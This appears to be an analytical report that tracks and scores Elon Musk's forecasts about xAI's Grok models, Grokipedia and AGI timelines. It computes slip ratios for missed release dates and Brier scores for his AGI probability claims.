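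### Grokipedia and "the entire corpus of human knowledge"

Musk's June 2025 plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" had no deadline. It led to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes and checks. In early October 2025 Musk said it would launch within two weeks, according to Creative Bloq. He postponed it, saying xAI needed to "purge out the propaganda", and it went online on 27 October. If he made the forecast on 5 October, the site was 8 days late and the slip ratio was about 1.6.

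Grokipedia opened with more than 800,000 articles, when the English Wikipedia had over seven million, and grew to about 5.6 million by early 2026. An encyclopedia only summarises what people know, and much of Grokipedia's text was not new. Musk said the team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change them, but some came out almost word for word the same.

Grok was also supposed to remove errors, but it has added some. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, found that Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's article on the singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017. Grok made no updates to Grokipedia from late April 2026 until September.

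## Grok 5: a release date that kept moving

On 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, Musk wrote on X that Grok 5 would be out "before the end of this year" and would be "crushingly good". By 6 December 2026 Grok 5 was 340 days late, the longest delay in any of his Grok forecasts so far.

### Every date so far

The table lists Musk's dates for Grok 5 in order, along with three statements about its training that set no release date.

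| Date | Occasion | Statement | Last day of target | Days away | Days late on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | post on X | out "before the end of this year" | 31 December 2025 | 146 | 340 |
| September 2025 | post on X | training to start within weeks | none | – | – |
| 14 November 2025 | Ron Baron's investment conference | out in the first quarter of 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 137 | 250 |
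| about 10 December 2025 | post on X | out in a few months | about 10 April 2026 | 121 | 240 |
| 6 January 2026 | xAI's funding announcement | "currently in training" | none | – | – |
| 20 May 2026 | SpaceX's share-offering document | "currently being trained" | none | – | – |
| 4 August 2026 | SpaceX's earnings call | "should be out before the end of this year" | 31 December 2026 | 149 | not yet due |
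| 10 November 2026 | reply on X | "should exceed Opus 5.5" within "2 or 3 months" | 10 February 2027 | 92 | not yet due |

IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026) reproduces the August 2025 post and reports the target Musk gave at the conference. ChainCatcher reported the December remark, which gives the vaguest date; the table treats "a few" as four. xAI made its January statement while announcing that it had raised $20 billion, according to LatestLY's *Grok 5 Release in 2026* (2026).

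The main score uses the first target:

slip ratio so far = 486 ÷ 146 ≈ 3.3

This ratio will keep rising until xAI releases Grok 5. It would be 3.5 if the release came on 31 December 2026, and 3.8 if it came on 10 February 2027. The target from November 2025 has a slightly better ratio so far, at 2.8.

### Always about five months away

In August 2025, Musk said Grok 5 would be released before the end of the year, which was 146 days away. When he spoke to SpaceX's investors 362 days later, he made almost the same promise for the end of 2026, which was 149 days away.

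His latest date is closer, but not by much:

time that passed, 7 August 2025 to 10 November 2026: 460 days

movement of the target, 31 December 2025 to 10 February 2027: 406 days

So in 460 days the expected release came 54 days nearer, or about 12 days for every 100 that passed. If that trend continued, the release would come around the start of 2029. Five statements are too few to support that forecast, but the trend does show how little anyone could learn from the dates about progress on the model.

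Musk replaced the original deadline with the first-quarter target when it was still 47 days away. But when the first quarter ended without Grok 5, he seems to have stopped talking publicly about a release date. *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, an article from the Swedish news service Omni, noted in June 2026 that he had last mentioned a launch date the previous November. It overlooked his vaguer remark in December, but that makes little difference. He next gave a date on 4 August, 126 days after the end of the first quarter.

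Musk's wording about Grok 5 also became a little weaker, from "will be out" in 2025 to "should be out" in 2026.

The statement of 10 November is the hardest to score, because it was about when Grok 5 would beat a rival, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. IBTimes UK reported it as a reply to a user who had asked how Grok 4.8 compared with that model. Read most plainly, it means that a better Grok will be available within the period Musk gave. The earliest date in that period, two months away, was 10 January, which is after the year-end target he had given investors. He could also have meant that xAI would release Grok 5 in December and keep improving it until it overtook Opus 5.5, much as it updated Grok 4.20 during its beta. He has not formally withdrawn the year-end date, and 25 days remained on 6 December. But xAI had not yet put Grok 4.8 on general release, so he looks very likely to miss it.

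### What SpaceX told investors

In the spring of 2026 SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. US law required it to first file a registration statement describing its business and risks. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted a passage from the filing of 20 May in which SpaceX gave Grok 5 as an example of its own AI work and said the model was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", the company's second large data centre in the Memphis area. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) quoted another passage, in which SpaceX expected its next-generation model to reach "multiple trillions of parameters", which it called a "step change" in reasoning and intelligence. Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size.

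Neither passage gives a release date, and SpaceX had good reason to leave one out. A company is liable for false statements of important facts in a registration statement. US law partly protects listed companies when an honest forecast turns out wrong, but not in a first public sale of shares. SpaceX warned in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, that its forward-looking statements faced many risks outside its control. This liability also makes "currently being trained" better evidence than a post on X, so some version of Grok 5 was almost certainly in training that May.

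But "in training" could mean anything from the first week of pretraining to the last week of RL. Musk had already described Grok 5 as in training at the November conference, 187 days before the filing. He once expected Grok 3's training to take three or four months, so six months would be long for a single pretraining run. xAI may have restarted training, or it may have been preparing for a much longer run from the beginning, but the filings don't show which.

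Buyers of the shares therefore knew that Grok 5 existed but not when to expect it. Omni called this the forgotten question of the largest stock-market listing in history.

Musk answered it on the earnings call of 4 August, after the shares had begun trading. He also said that Grok 5's training would include all the data SpaceX had produced in about 25 years (SpaceX, 2026). SpaceX's head of investor relations had opened the call with the standard warning that actual results could differ materially from the company's predictions.

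### The reasons Musk has given

Musk does not appear to have directly explained any of the Grok 5 delays, though he has given reasons for trouble at the company as a whole and for the delay to Grok 4.8.

In March 2026 Musk complained that xAI's coding tools could not keep up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. He then said xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it completely, according to The Signal, a newsletter. Executives from SpaceX and Tesla came in to assess the remaining staff and dismissed those they judged too weak. Musk's last two co-founders left about two weeks after his remarks.

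A rebuild like that would delay almost any project, because engineers who know why a training run uses particular settings are hard to replace partway through, and people who are unsure of their jobs probably work less well. But Musk made these remarks in March, so the rebuild can't explain why Grok 5 missed December 2025. At most, the problems that led to the rebuild were already slowing the work. The rebuild better explains why Grok 5 missed the end of March and why months of silence followed.

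Musk gave the software rewrite he had announced in November as the reason for Grok 4.8. xAI had replaced JAX, Google's toolkit for machine learning, and SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, with its own code in C and C++. IBTimes UK reported that Starlink engineers had helped, and that Musk thought the software that moves data through Starlink's satellite network was well suited to AI training.

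Grok 5 has probably had to wait for the new software too, since it would be odd for xAI to build it for one model and then train the next on the old version. The rewrite may eventually make training faster, but it can only account for the later part of the delay, because xAI released three other models between July and September.

### Size and the data centre

The other causes are inferences from what xAI was doing at the time. The planned size of the model is an obvious one. Musk told Baron's conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, and ChainCatcher gave the same figure, twice the size of Grok 4. A common rule of thumb for the work involved in pretraining is:

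calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. Doubling the size of the model doubles the computation if the amount of text stays the same, and quadruples it if the text doubles too. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the rule counts only the parameters used. The comparison still roughly holds if Grok 4 and Grok 5 use similar shares of their parameters.

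xAI did not yet have most of the computers for this when Musk made his first forecast. Companies measure data centres by the electric power they can use, and SpaceX gave investors these figures for its total computing capacity:

| Date | Capacity |
|---|---|
| end of June 2025 | 0.4 gigawatts |
| end of March 2026 | 1.0 gigawatts |
| end of June 2026 | 1.4 gigawatts |

SpaceX reported that Colossus II came online in 91 days, compared with 122 for the first Colossus. But a data centre can come online long before all its chips are installed, and capacity still grew by 40% in the second quarter of 2026.

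Grok 3's timeline suggests that the first date for Grok 5 was unrealistic even if nothing went wrong. xAI took 210 days to get from the announced start of Grok 3's training to its release. In September 2025 Musk said Grok 5's training was still a few weeks off. If it began on 1 October and moved at the same pace, Grok 5 would have come out on 29 April 2026, after his first two targets, and that allows no extra time for a larger model. The late start is probably the best explanation for the missed December date, and Musk was in a position to know about it when he made the forecast.

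A shortage of computers explains much less of the delay after that. In early May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of the first Colossus data centre (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). According to SpaceX's filing, the agreements covered capacity at both sites, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or $15 billion a year at the full rate. If xAI had badly needed those chips to finish Grok 5, it would probably not have rented them to Anthropic, whose model it now hopes to beat.

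Some observers concluded that Musk was losing interest in AI models. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), an article from the news site Puck, suggested that with xAI behind its rivals, its spare computing power looked too valuable to use on Grok. SpaceX's finances support part of this argument. Its AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from renting out computers, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Musk also told investors in August that he expected to use only about 10% of SpaceX's computing capacity to train Grok.

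That percentage could still be a lot of computing power. Musk was answering a question about 2027, and he expected total capacity to be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5 by the end of that year. A tenth of the midpoint, 7.5 gigawatts, is 0.75, nearly twice the company's entire capacity in mid-2025. Renting out computers may have slowed Grok 5, but it doesn't show that Musk had given up on it.

### The merger and the turn to smaller models

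SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026, between the first missed target and the second. A merger takes up managers' time, and this one was followed directly by a share sale, but it also gave xAI access to far more money. Musk still controlled the decision about Grok 5, since he expected to hold about 82% of SpaceX's votes after the offering. There is no direct evidence that the merger delayed the model. Its clearest effect may have been to change the plan by making 25 years of rocket and satellite data available for training.

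The turn to smaller models is better supported. *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models*, a post on a personal blog (alby13, 2026), reports that on 8 April 2026 Musk listed seven models in training at Colossus II. One was a new version of the video generator, four had 1 or 1.5 trillion parameters, one had 6 trillion and one had 10 trillion. The 6-trillion-parameter model matches the planned size of Grok 5, but the list did not use that name.

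xAI finished the small ones first. Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters, and in late June it was due to replace a model with only 0.5 trillion that was then answering most questions on X, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Musk said at the same time that a new model trained from scratch would follow every month for the rest of the year. Grok 4.6 was planned at 1.5 trillion parameters and Grok 4.7 at 2.1 trillion, as Qazinform's *Musk sets August target for Grok 4.6 launch* reported.

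By the rule of thumb above, one pretraining run for a model with 6 trillion parameters takes as much computation as four runs at 1.5 trillion on the same amount of text. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, and a failed training run costs less. One of the smaller models, Grok 4.6, soon scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). After that, xAI had less need to rush out a model four times the size. Musk has not said that he prioritized the smaller models over Grok 5, but the order of the releases suggests it, and this is probably the main reason the delay grew from a few months to almost a year.

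The Grok 5 forecast remains unmet. Grok 4 may have been Grok 3.5 under another name, but none of these models seems to have been a renamed Grok 5. Musk used both names during the same period for models of very different sizes, and he was still promising Grok 5 after Grok 4.7 came out. A much better Grok did arrive, but in July 2026 rather than by the end of 2025.

xAI could still meet Musk's year-end forecast by releasing a smaller model as Grok 5. It has not committed to a final size, and the model Musk described in August 2026, trained on SpaceX's data, already differed from the one he had promised a year earlier. A model with 2 or 3 trillion parameters released under that name this month would count, though investors who had heard about 6 trillion might feel they were still waiting.

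## The 10% chance that Grok 5 would be AGI

In September 2025, before xAI had started to train Grok 5, Musk began saying that the model might be artificial general intelligence (AGI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* reported that he wrote on 17 September that he now thought xAI "has a chance of reaching AGI" with it, and added, "Never thought that before". He may have thought so before, however, because LatestLY's *Grok 5 Training To Begin Soon* (2025) also quotes an earlier remark that the model had "a shot at being true AGI".

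Musk was replying to a post that celebrated Grok 4's record results on the ARC-AGI puzzles, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Holy Grail of AI?'*. Those results were weak grounds for a forecast about Grok 5 because they came from a different model and measured one narrow skill. Rivals have since scored much higher on such tests without settling whether AGI exists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series.

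On a Saturday in October, Musk wrote that his estimate of the chance that Grok 5 would be AGI was "now at 10% and rising". When somebody praised the forecast, he replied that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Mocks Elon Musk’s AGI Claim to His Face*.

In another post that autumn, Musk defined AGI as an AI "capable of doing anything a human with a computer can do". He distinguished this from an AI that could outthink the whole of humanity and its machines together, which he thought was probably three to five years away, between late 2028 and late 2030. He also said Grok 5 would be better at AI engineering than Andrej Karpathy, IBTimes UK reported.

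Musk's definition doesn't make clear which human he meant. The model might only have to match a competent person at each ordinary computer job, or it might have to match the best person at every one, from designing chips to writing novels. The comparison with Karpathy suggests the harder standard, at least for AI engineering. In 2024 Musk had used another definition, "smarter than the smartest human", which isn't clearly easier or harder to meet, because a model could outthink everyone on a difficult proof and still fail to book a holiday properly.

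### What a forecast of 10% commits him to

Musk's 10% meant that he thought Grok 5 would most likely not be AGI, so a model that falls short wouldn't refute him. Only a long series of such forecasts could show that 10% was too high. If 29 separate events each had a 10% chance and none of them happened, that would be surprising:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, or just under 5%

Musk has made only one forecast of this kind for Grok, but the Brier score, where lower is better, can still show how good or bad his score could be. The table compares his 10% with 50% and with 100%, the literal reading of his "will be AGI".

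| Forecast | Score if Grok 5 is AGI | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 50% | (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.50 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 100% | (1 − 1)² = 0 | (1 − 0)² = 1 |

Which forecast was wisest depends on the real chance, which nobody knows. Call it q. On average, the forecast of 10% would score:

0.81 × q + 0.01 × (1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.8q

Musk's 10% forecast had a better expected Brier score than a 50% forecast if the real chance that Grok 5 would be AGI was below 30%. The flat prediction that it "will be AGI" would do better than 10% only if the real chance was above 55%.

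If Grok 5 turns out not to be AGI, Musk's first post will score an excellent 0.01 and his second will score 1, the worst possible. The average is about 0.5, twice the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50%. It would be unfair to judge him by either post alone.

"Indistinguishable from AGI" can't be defended as a weaker claim than "AGI" under Musk's own definition, which depends entirely on what the model can do. If nobody can find a computer task that a person can do and Grok 5 can't, the model meets that definition. MindStudio's *Elon Musk Said 'Grok 5' When Asked About AGI*, a blog post from a company that sells AI tools, treats the phrase as a claim about how the model will seem to its users, who might be fooled. That reading could make it a weaker claim under some other definitions.

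### Was the number "rising"?

"Rising" could simply mean that the estimate had been lower. That fits the September post, in which Musk said he had never thought before then that xAI had a chance.

It could also mean that he expected the number to keep going up, which would be a mistake. Someone who expects to believe 20% next month, on average, already has reason to believe 20% today. A sound estimate of 10% has to allow for bad news as well as good. For example, there might be an even chance that the next training results raise it to 15% or lower it to 5%:

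0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10%

Grok 5's training can barely have begun by October, so Musk can't have had many results to go on. His 10% estimate must have rested mostly on xAI's plans and on how well Grok 4 had done.

He doesn't appear to have published another percentage since. When somebody asked him in spring 2026 whether one of xAI's coming models would achieve AGI, he answered "Grok 5". According to the Chinese report *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (凤凰网, 2026), he gave much the same reply in September 2026 to a user who asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, and added that Grok 5 might surpass everything available at the time. Both replies sound like more than 10%, but neither contains a number.

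By 10 November, Musk was forecasting only that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5". That is a far smaller claim than AGI, though he called Anthropic's model a "masterpiece" in the same exchange. Anthropic had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 the day before, and recommends it over Opus 5.5 for particularly demanding work. Grok 5 could therefore exceed Opus 5.5 and still not be the best model on sale.

The delay has probably made his October forecast easier to meet. When he gave the 10% figure, he expected to release Grok 5 within months. A model that comes out a year or more later will benefit from what the field has learned in the meantime, including from rivals' work. If Grok 5 turns out to be AGI in 2027, that won't show that 10% was a good estimate for the model he planned to release in 2025.

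### The smartest AI "by a significant margin"

Musk gave no percentage for his other claims about Grok 5. At Ron Baron's investment conference in November 2025, he said it would be "the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. A personal blog, batteryhob (2025), quotes him as adding "in every metric, without exception".

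The short version is testable. On its release day, Grok 5 would need to beat every other public model on a broad independent measure, such as the Artificial Analysis index, by clearly more than the measure's margin of error.

The long version has become impossible, because rivals have nearly run out of room on some tests. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on three of them, and even a flawless Grok 5 could lead by no more than this:

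| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Largest possible lead for Grok 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (puzzles) | 99.9% | 0.1 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 98% | 2 points |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 100% | none |

A fairer reading would leave out tests that a rival has already mastered, since Musk can hardly have meant them. The claim would still be extremely hard to meet. He made a similar claim for Grok 3, which scored below Google's model on a test in xAI's own table.

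### "Nearly perfect" on Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2026 Musk said that Grok 5 "might end up being nearly perfect" on Humanity's Last Exam and would probably point out errors in the questions, LatestLY reported. This was a weaker claim than his promise at Baron's conference. He also said that Grok 4 had scored 52% without the visual questions. xAI's figure was 50.7%, for the much more expensive Grok 4 Heavy.

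No model is close to perfect yet. The table combines companies' own results, collected by the site AI Stats, with independent ones from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Date | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 58.7% | OpenAI, with tools |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 64.7% | Anthropic, with tools |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 64.5% | Anthropic, with tools |
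| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 54.9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 55.5% | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | autumn 2026 | 61.4% | Artificial Analysis |

The two sets aren't directly comparable, as Fable 5's two scores show.

It is hard to say what score would count as "nearly perfect", because the exam's wrong official answers may limit even a model that knew everything to about 85%. Such a model could also explain what was wrong with the remaining questions, so Musk's remark about errors is consistent with the first half of his claim. A score of 98% on the original questions would be suspicious, because a model could most easily reproduce the wrong answers if it had already seen them. The best test would use the corrected questions, with web access switched off. Opus 5.5 is still more than 20 points short of even 85%.

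### Better than Karpathy, and better than T1

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on a podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away. Fortune (2025) reported that he called his timelines "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions, but said ten years was still very optimistic.

Musk responded to a clip from the interview by challenging Karpathy to a coding contest against Grok 5, which he compared to the chess match Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Karpathy declined, saying that he would rather work with Grok than compete against it and that his own contribution to such a match would "trend to ~zero". Tom's Hardware's *Musk challenges legendary AI researcher Karpathy to an AI coding showdown* listed the requirements for a fair contest: public problems, a fixed length, the same tools and computing power for both sides, and independent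 scoring.

Even a fair coding contest would test the wrong skills. Contest problems have known solutions and take minutes or hours, while an AI engineer has to decide which experiments are worth running and notice when a result is too good to be true. A better test would give Karpathy and Grok 5 the same chips and a few weeks each to train a small model, then compare the models. The organisers would also have to decide whether Karpathy could use an AI of his own. That matters more now than in 2025 because he joined Anthropic's Claude pretraining team in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

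Musk set his clearest test for Grok 5 in November 2025, when he challenged the best *League of Legends* team to play it in 2026. *League of Legends* is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok* reported that T1, the six-time world champions, accepted.

Musk set sensible conditions for the match. Grok would see the game as a person does, react no faster than a person, and was supposed to learn by reading the instructions and experimenting, according to Outlook Respawn's *Musk Challenges Grok 5 AI to Compete* (2025). OpenAI's program beat the world champions at a similar game, *Dota 2*, in 2019, but only after an enormous amount of practice, and it read the state of the game directly from the software. If Grok 5 beat T1 under Musk's rules, that would be strong evidence of general ability,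 and the result would be clear. There is no sign that the match has taken place, and the year Musk set for it ends on 31 December.

### Musk's dates for AGI in general

Musk has also predicted when some AI, not necessarily Grok, would match or surpass people. His forecasts use different definitions, so the table gives the claim as well as the date.

| Made | Claim | Last day of target | Days ahead | On 6 December 2026 |
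|---|---|---|---|---|
| by June 2022 | AGI in 2029 | 31 December 2029 | about 2,770 | not yet due |
| 13 March 2024 | probably smarter than any single human "next year" | 31 December 2025 | 658 | failed |
| 8 April 2024 | smarter than any one human "around the end of next year" | 31 December 2025 | 632 | failed |
| late October 2024 | able to do anything a human can within a year or two | late October 2026 | about 730 | failed |
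| early January 2026 | AGI this year | 31 December 2026 | about 355 | not yet due |
| late January 2026 | "might" be smarter than any human this year | 31 December 2026 | about 340 | not yet due |
| late January 2026 | the same, "no later than next year" | 31 December 2027 | about 710 | not yet due |
| June 2026 | smarter than humans in every way within "a year or two" | June 2028 | about 730 | not yet due |

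ModernGhana's *‘AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029’* reproduced the March 2024 post. Musk made the April forecast in the interview with Nicolai Tangen and called it "my guess". Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, pointed out that Musk had previously not expected full AGI until 2029, so he had brought his date forward by about four years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI ‘goes bad’*, reported that Musk made the October forecast at an investment summit in Riyadh.

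The two forecasts for the end of 2025 failed by Musk's own account. Three weeks after the deadline, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that such an AI might exist by the end of 2026, according to the forum's transcript. This suggests he didn't think it existed yet. The models of 2025 did beat almost everyone on exams, but people normally mean more than that by "smarter than any human".

The October 2024 forecast was more clearly wrong, because "anything that a human can do" includes cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. If Musk meant only work on a computer, the forecast was much closer to being right, though still wrong.

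Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, has twice tried to get Musk to bet on his dates. In 2022, he and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered a wager against the 2029 date (Fortune, 2022). In April 2024, Marcus offered to bet $1 million that AI smarter than the smartest humans would not arrive by the end of 2025, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the stake to $10 million (*$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). Days later, Marcus wrote that Musk had not replied and that a prediction market gave a 93% chance that he wouldn't accept.

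If Musk really thought his forecast was more likely than not, an even-money bet was a good one. At 60%, for example, the $1 million offer was worth $200,000 to him on average:

0.6 × $1 million − 0.4 × $1 million = $200,000

But his silence is weak evidence about what he believed. Neither stake was worth much to someone with hundreds of billions of dollars, and accepting would have given a critic a lot of publicity.

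Since 2024, Musk has usually set the latest date in his forecasts 20 months to two years ahead. In the roughly 820 days from March 2024 to June 2026, that date moved about 890 days later. This comparison is somewhat unfair to him because the June 2026 claim is stronger than the March 2024 one. NDTV's *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways* quotes him as expecting AI to be "unequivocally smarter than humans in every way, including in innovation".

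He has also pushed back his forecast for an AI smarter than all of humanity together, though by a little less. In March 2024 he said 2029. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026, on the podcast *Moonshots*, he was "confident" it would happen by 2030. Later that month in Davos he said 2030 or 2031.

Musk's forecast of AGI in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the 10% chance he gave Grok 5. In January 2026 xAI expected to release Grok 5 within three months, so it was the company's best hope for the year. Either Musk thought a rival or a later Grok would probably get there, or he had raised his 10% a great deal in three months and never said by how much. He had told xAI's staff in December that the company itself might reach AGI as soon as 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff*. That remark leaked from a private meeting, so it doesn't count as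 a public forecast.

### Has AGI already arrived?

On 22 November 2026 Musk claimed more than AGI, writing, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced two days earlier that he and Claude had proved it.

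If Musk is right, his forecast of March 2024 came true late. Counting from his announcement, it was 326 days late:

slip ratio = (658 + 326) ÷ 658 ≈ 1.5

That would be a respectable result for such an ambitious forecast and better than his record on Grok 5, but it would also mean Anthropic had got there first.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots still cannot match an untrained eight-year-old. These are good objections to the idea that AI surpasses people at everything, but they have little bearing on Musk's 2025 definition, which covers only what a person can do with a computer.

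Other people had already declared AGI achieved. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said, "I think we've achieved AGI". He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had defined AGI as an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang noted that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) pointed out that few AI researchers accept that definition, and that they don't agree on a better one.

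In the first half of 2026, most leaders of the main AI companies thought AGI was near. OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke in February of superintelligence within two years, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than people at almost everything not long after 2027, according to NDTV. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, also thought AGI was close. Like Musk, all three have products to sell, but they also see new models before the public does. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, thought AGI was far off. These views predate the Riemann proof, and some sceptics may have changed their minds since.

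Much of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. OpenAI officially defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". A model could meet that definition and still fail Musk's test, which requires it to do anything a person can do on a computer. Researchers at Google have proposed measuring a profile of abilities, such as memory, learning and attention, instead of using a single threshold.

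A profile suits today's models because their abilities are uneven. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of realistic tax work, an AI must review a client's records, spot problems the client may have missed and prepare reliable documents. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. Grok 4.7 passed 5% and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%.

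The pass mark is strict, and some human accountants would miss it too. But tax work is clearly something that people do with computers, and GPT-6 Astra failed about 19 in 20 attempts, although it can solve nearly every problem on FrontierMath's hardest tier. So AGI, as Musk defined it in October 2025, had probably not arrived by early December 2026. Grok 5 would have to be good at both tax returns and mathematics to meet that definition.

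## Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.8: a new model every month

On 28 June 2026, when Grok 5 was already six months late, Musk forecast that xAI would release a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, as IANS reported. The August model was supposed to have 2 trillion parameters. Since the forecast, xAI has released three models, the last in September. Only two were trained from scratch.

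### The forecast month by month

The words "from scratch" make this forecast much harder to meet. Pretraining produces a base model, which a company can turn into several products through more training, fine-tuning and RL. That is usually much quicker and cheaper than pretraining a new base. To meet the forecast, xAI had to pretrain a new base and release a model every month.

| Month | Release | Base model | Forecast met? |
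|---|---|---|---|
| July | Grok 4.5, 8 July | new, 1.5 trillion parameters | yes |
| August | Grok 4.6, 12 August | the same as Grok 4.5's | no |
| September | Grok 4.7, 21 September | new, 2.1 trillion parameters | yes |
| October | none | – | no |
| November | none | – | no |
| December | none by 6 December | – | not yet due |

Counting July as a "yes" gives Musk generous credit, because xAI had finished training Grok 4.5's base, which it called V9, in late May. The most expensive part of the first model was already done when he made the forecast.

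August's Grok 4.6 almost certainly reused V9, the base of Grok 4.5, although some reports had led readers to expect a bigger model. 0dev's *Elon Musk Announces Upcoming Release of 2T Parameter Grok 4.6 Model* gave it 2 trillion parameters, and tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7* said the base had grown. But LNT's *Grok 4.6 Is Coming* put it at 1.5 trillion parameters, the same as Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's launch post described a longer "supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5 had received and mentioned no new base. The company did announce a new base in September, when it wrote that Grok 4.7 "uses a new, larger base model compared to Grok 4.6".

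The 2-trillion-parameter model was therefore late as well. It arrived as Grok 4.7, 21 days after the end of August:

slip ratio = (64 + 21) ÷ 64 ≈ 1.3

No Grok model came out in October or November. In mid-November Musk planned a trial of Grok 4.8 with some users of Grok Bot, xAI's assistant for carrying out tasks. The trial is a borderline release, since a beta open to subscribers would count as one. But xAI decided who got the trial, and there is no sign that subscribers could choose to use the model, so it looks more like the 2025 trial of Grok 4.1 on live traffic. Counting it would add a model for November but still leave October without one.

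Musk's forecast of a new model every month failed, with xAI meeting it in two of the five months so far, or three if any new model counts, whatever its base. The releases were still fast by xAI's standards, because Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 came out within 75 days, while earlier versions had been two or three months apart. By 6 December, 76 days after Grok 4.7, xAI had not released a successor.

Musk's plan was ambitious but not absurd. Grok 4.5 took about six weeks to go from the end of pretraining to release. At that pace, monthly releases required one or two models in the later stages at any time while others were still in pretraining, and xAI did have several models in training that spring. But the schedule had no slack, so a problem with one model would delay the next, and each new base model was larger than the one before. xAI then rewrote its RL software for Grok 4.8, which would have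 disrupted almost any monthly schedule.

### Dates for each model

Musk also gave dates for the individual models, often several for the same one.

| Forecast | Made | Target | Release | Slip in days | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.4 in early May | about 17 April 2026 | about 10 May | never | none | none |
| Grok 4.5 three weeks after Grok 4.4 | about 17 April | about 31 May | 8 July | 38 | about 1.9 |
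| Grok 4.5 in two to three weeks | 25 May | 15 June | 8 July | 23 | 2.10 |
| Grok 4.5 "tomorrow" | 7 July | 8 July | 8 July | 0 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.6 around 7 August | late July | 7 August | 12 August | 5 | about 1.4 |
| Grok 4.7 by 21 August | late July | 21 August | 21 September | 31 | about 2.1 |
| Grok 4.7 in three to four weeks | about 12 August | 9 September | 21 September | 12 | 1.43 |
| Grok 4.7 in ten days | 2 September | 12 September | 21 September | 9 | 1.90 |
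| Grok 4.7 in a few more days | 12 September | 16 September | 21 September | 5 | 2.25 |
| Grok 4.8 after one or two weeks of polishing | mid-November | about 29 November | not out on 6 December | 7 so far | about 1.5 so far |

ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models* described an April roadmap that gave the first date for Grok 4.5. Grok 4.3 had gone into beta on 17 April, Grok 4.4 would follow in early May with 1 trillion parameters, and Grok 4.5 would come three weeks after that. If "early May" runs to the 10th, Grok 4.5 was due by the end of the month. xAI never released Grok 4.4.

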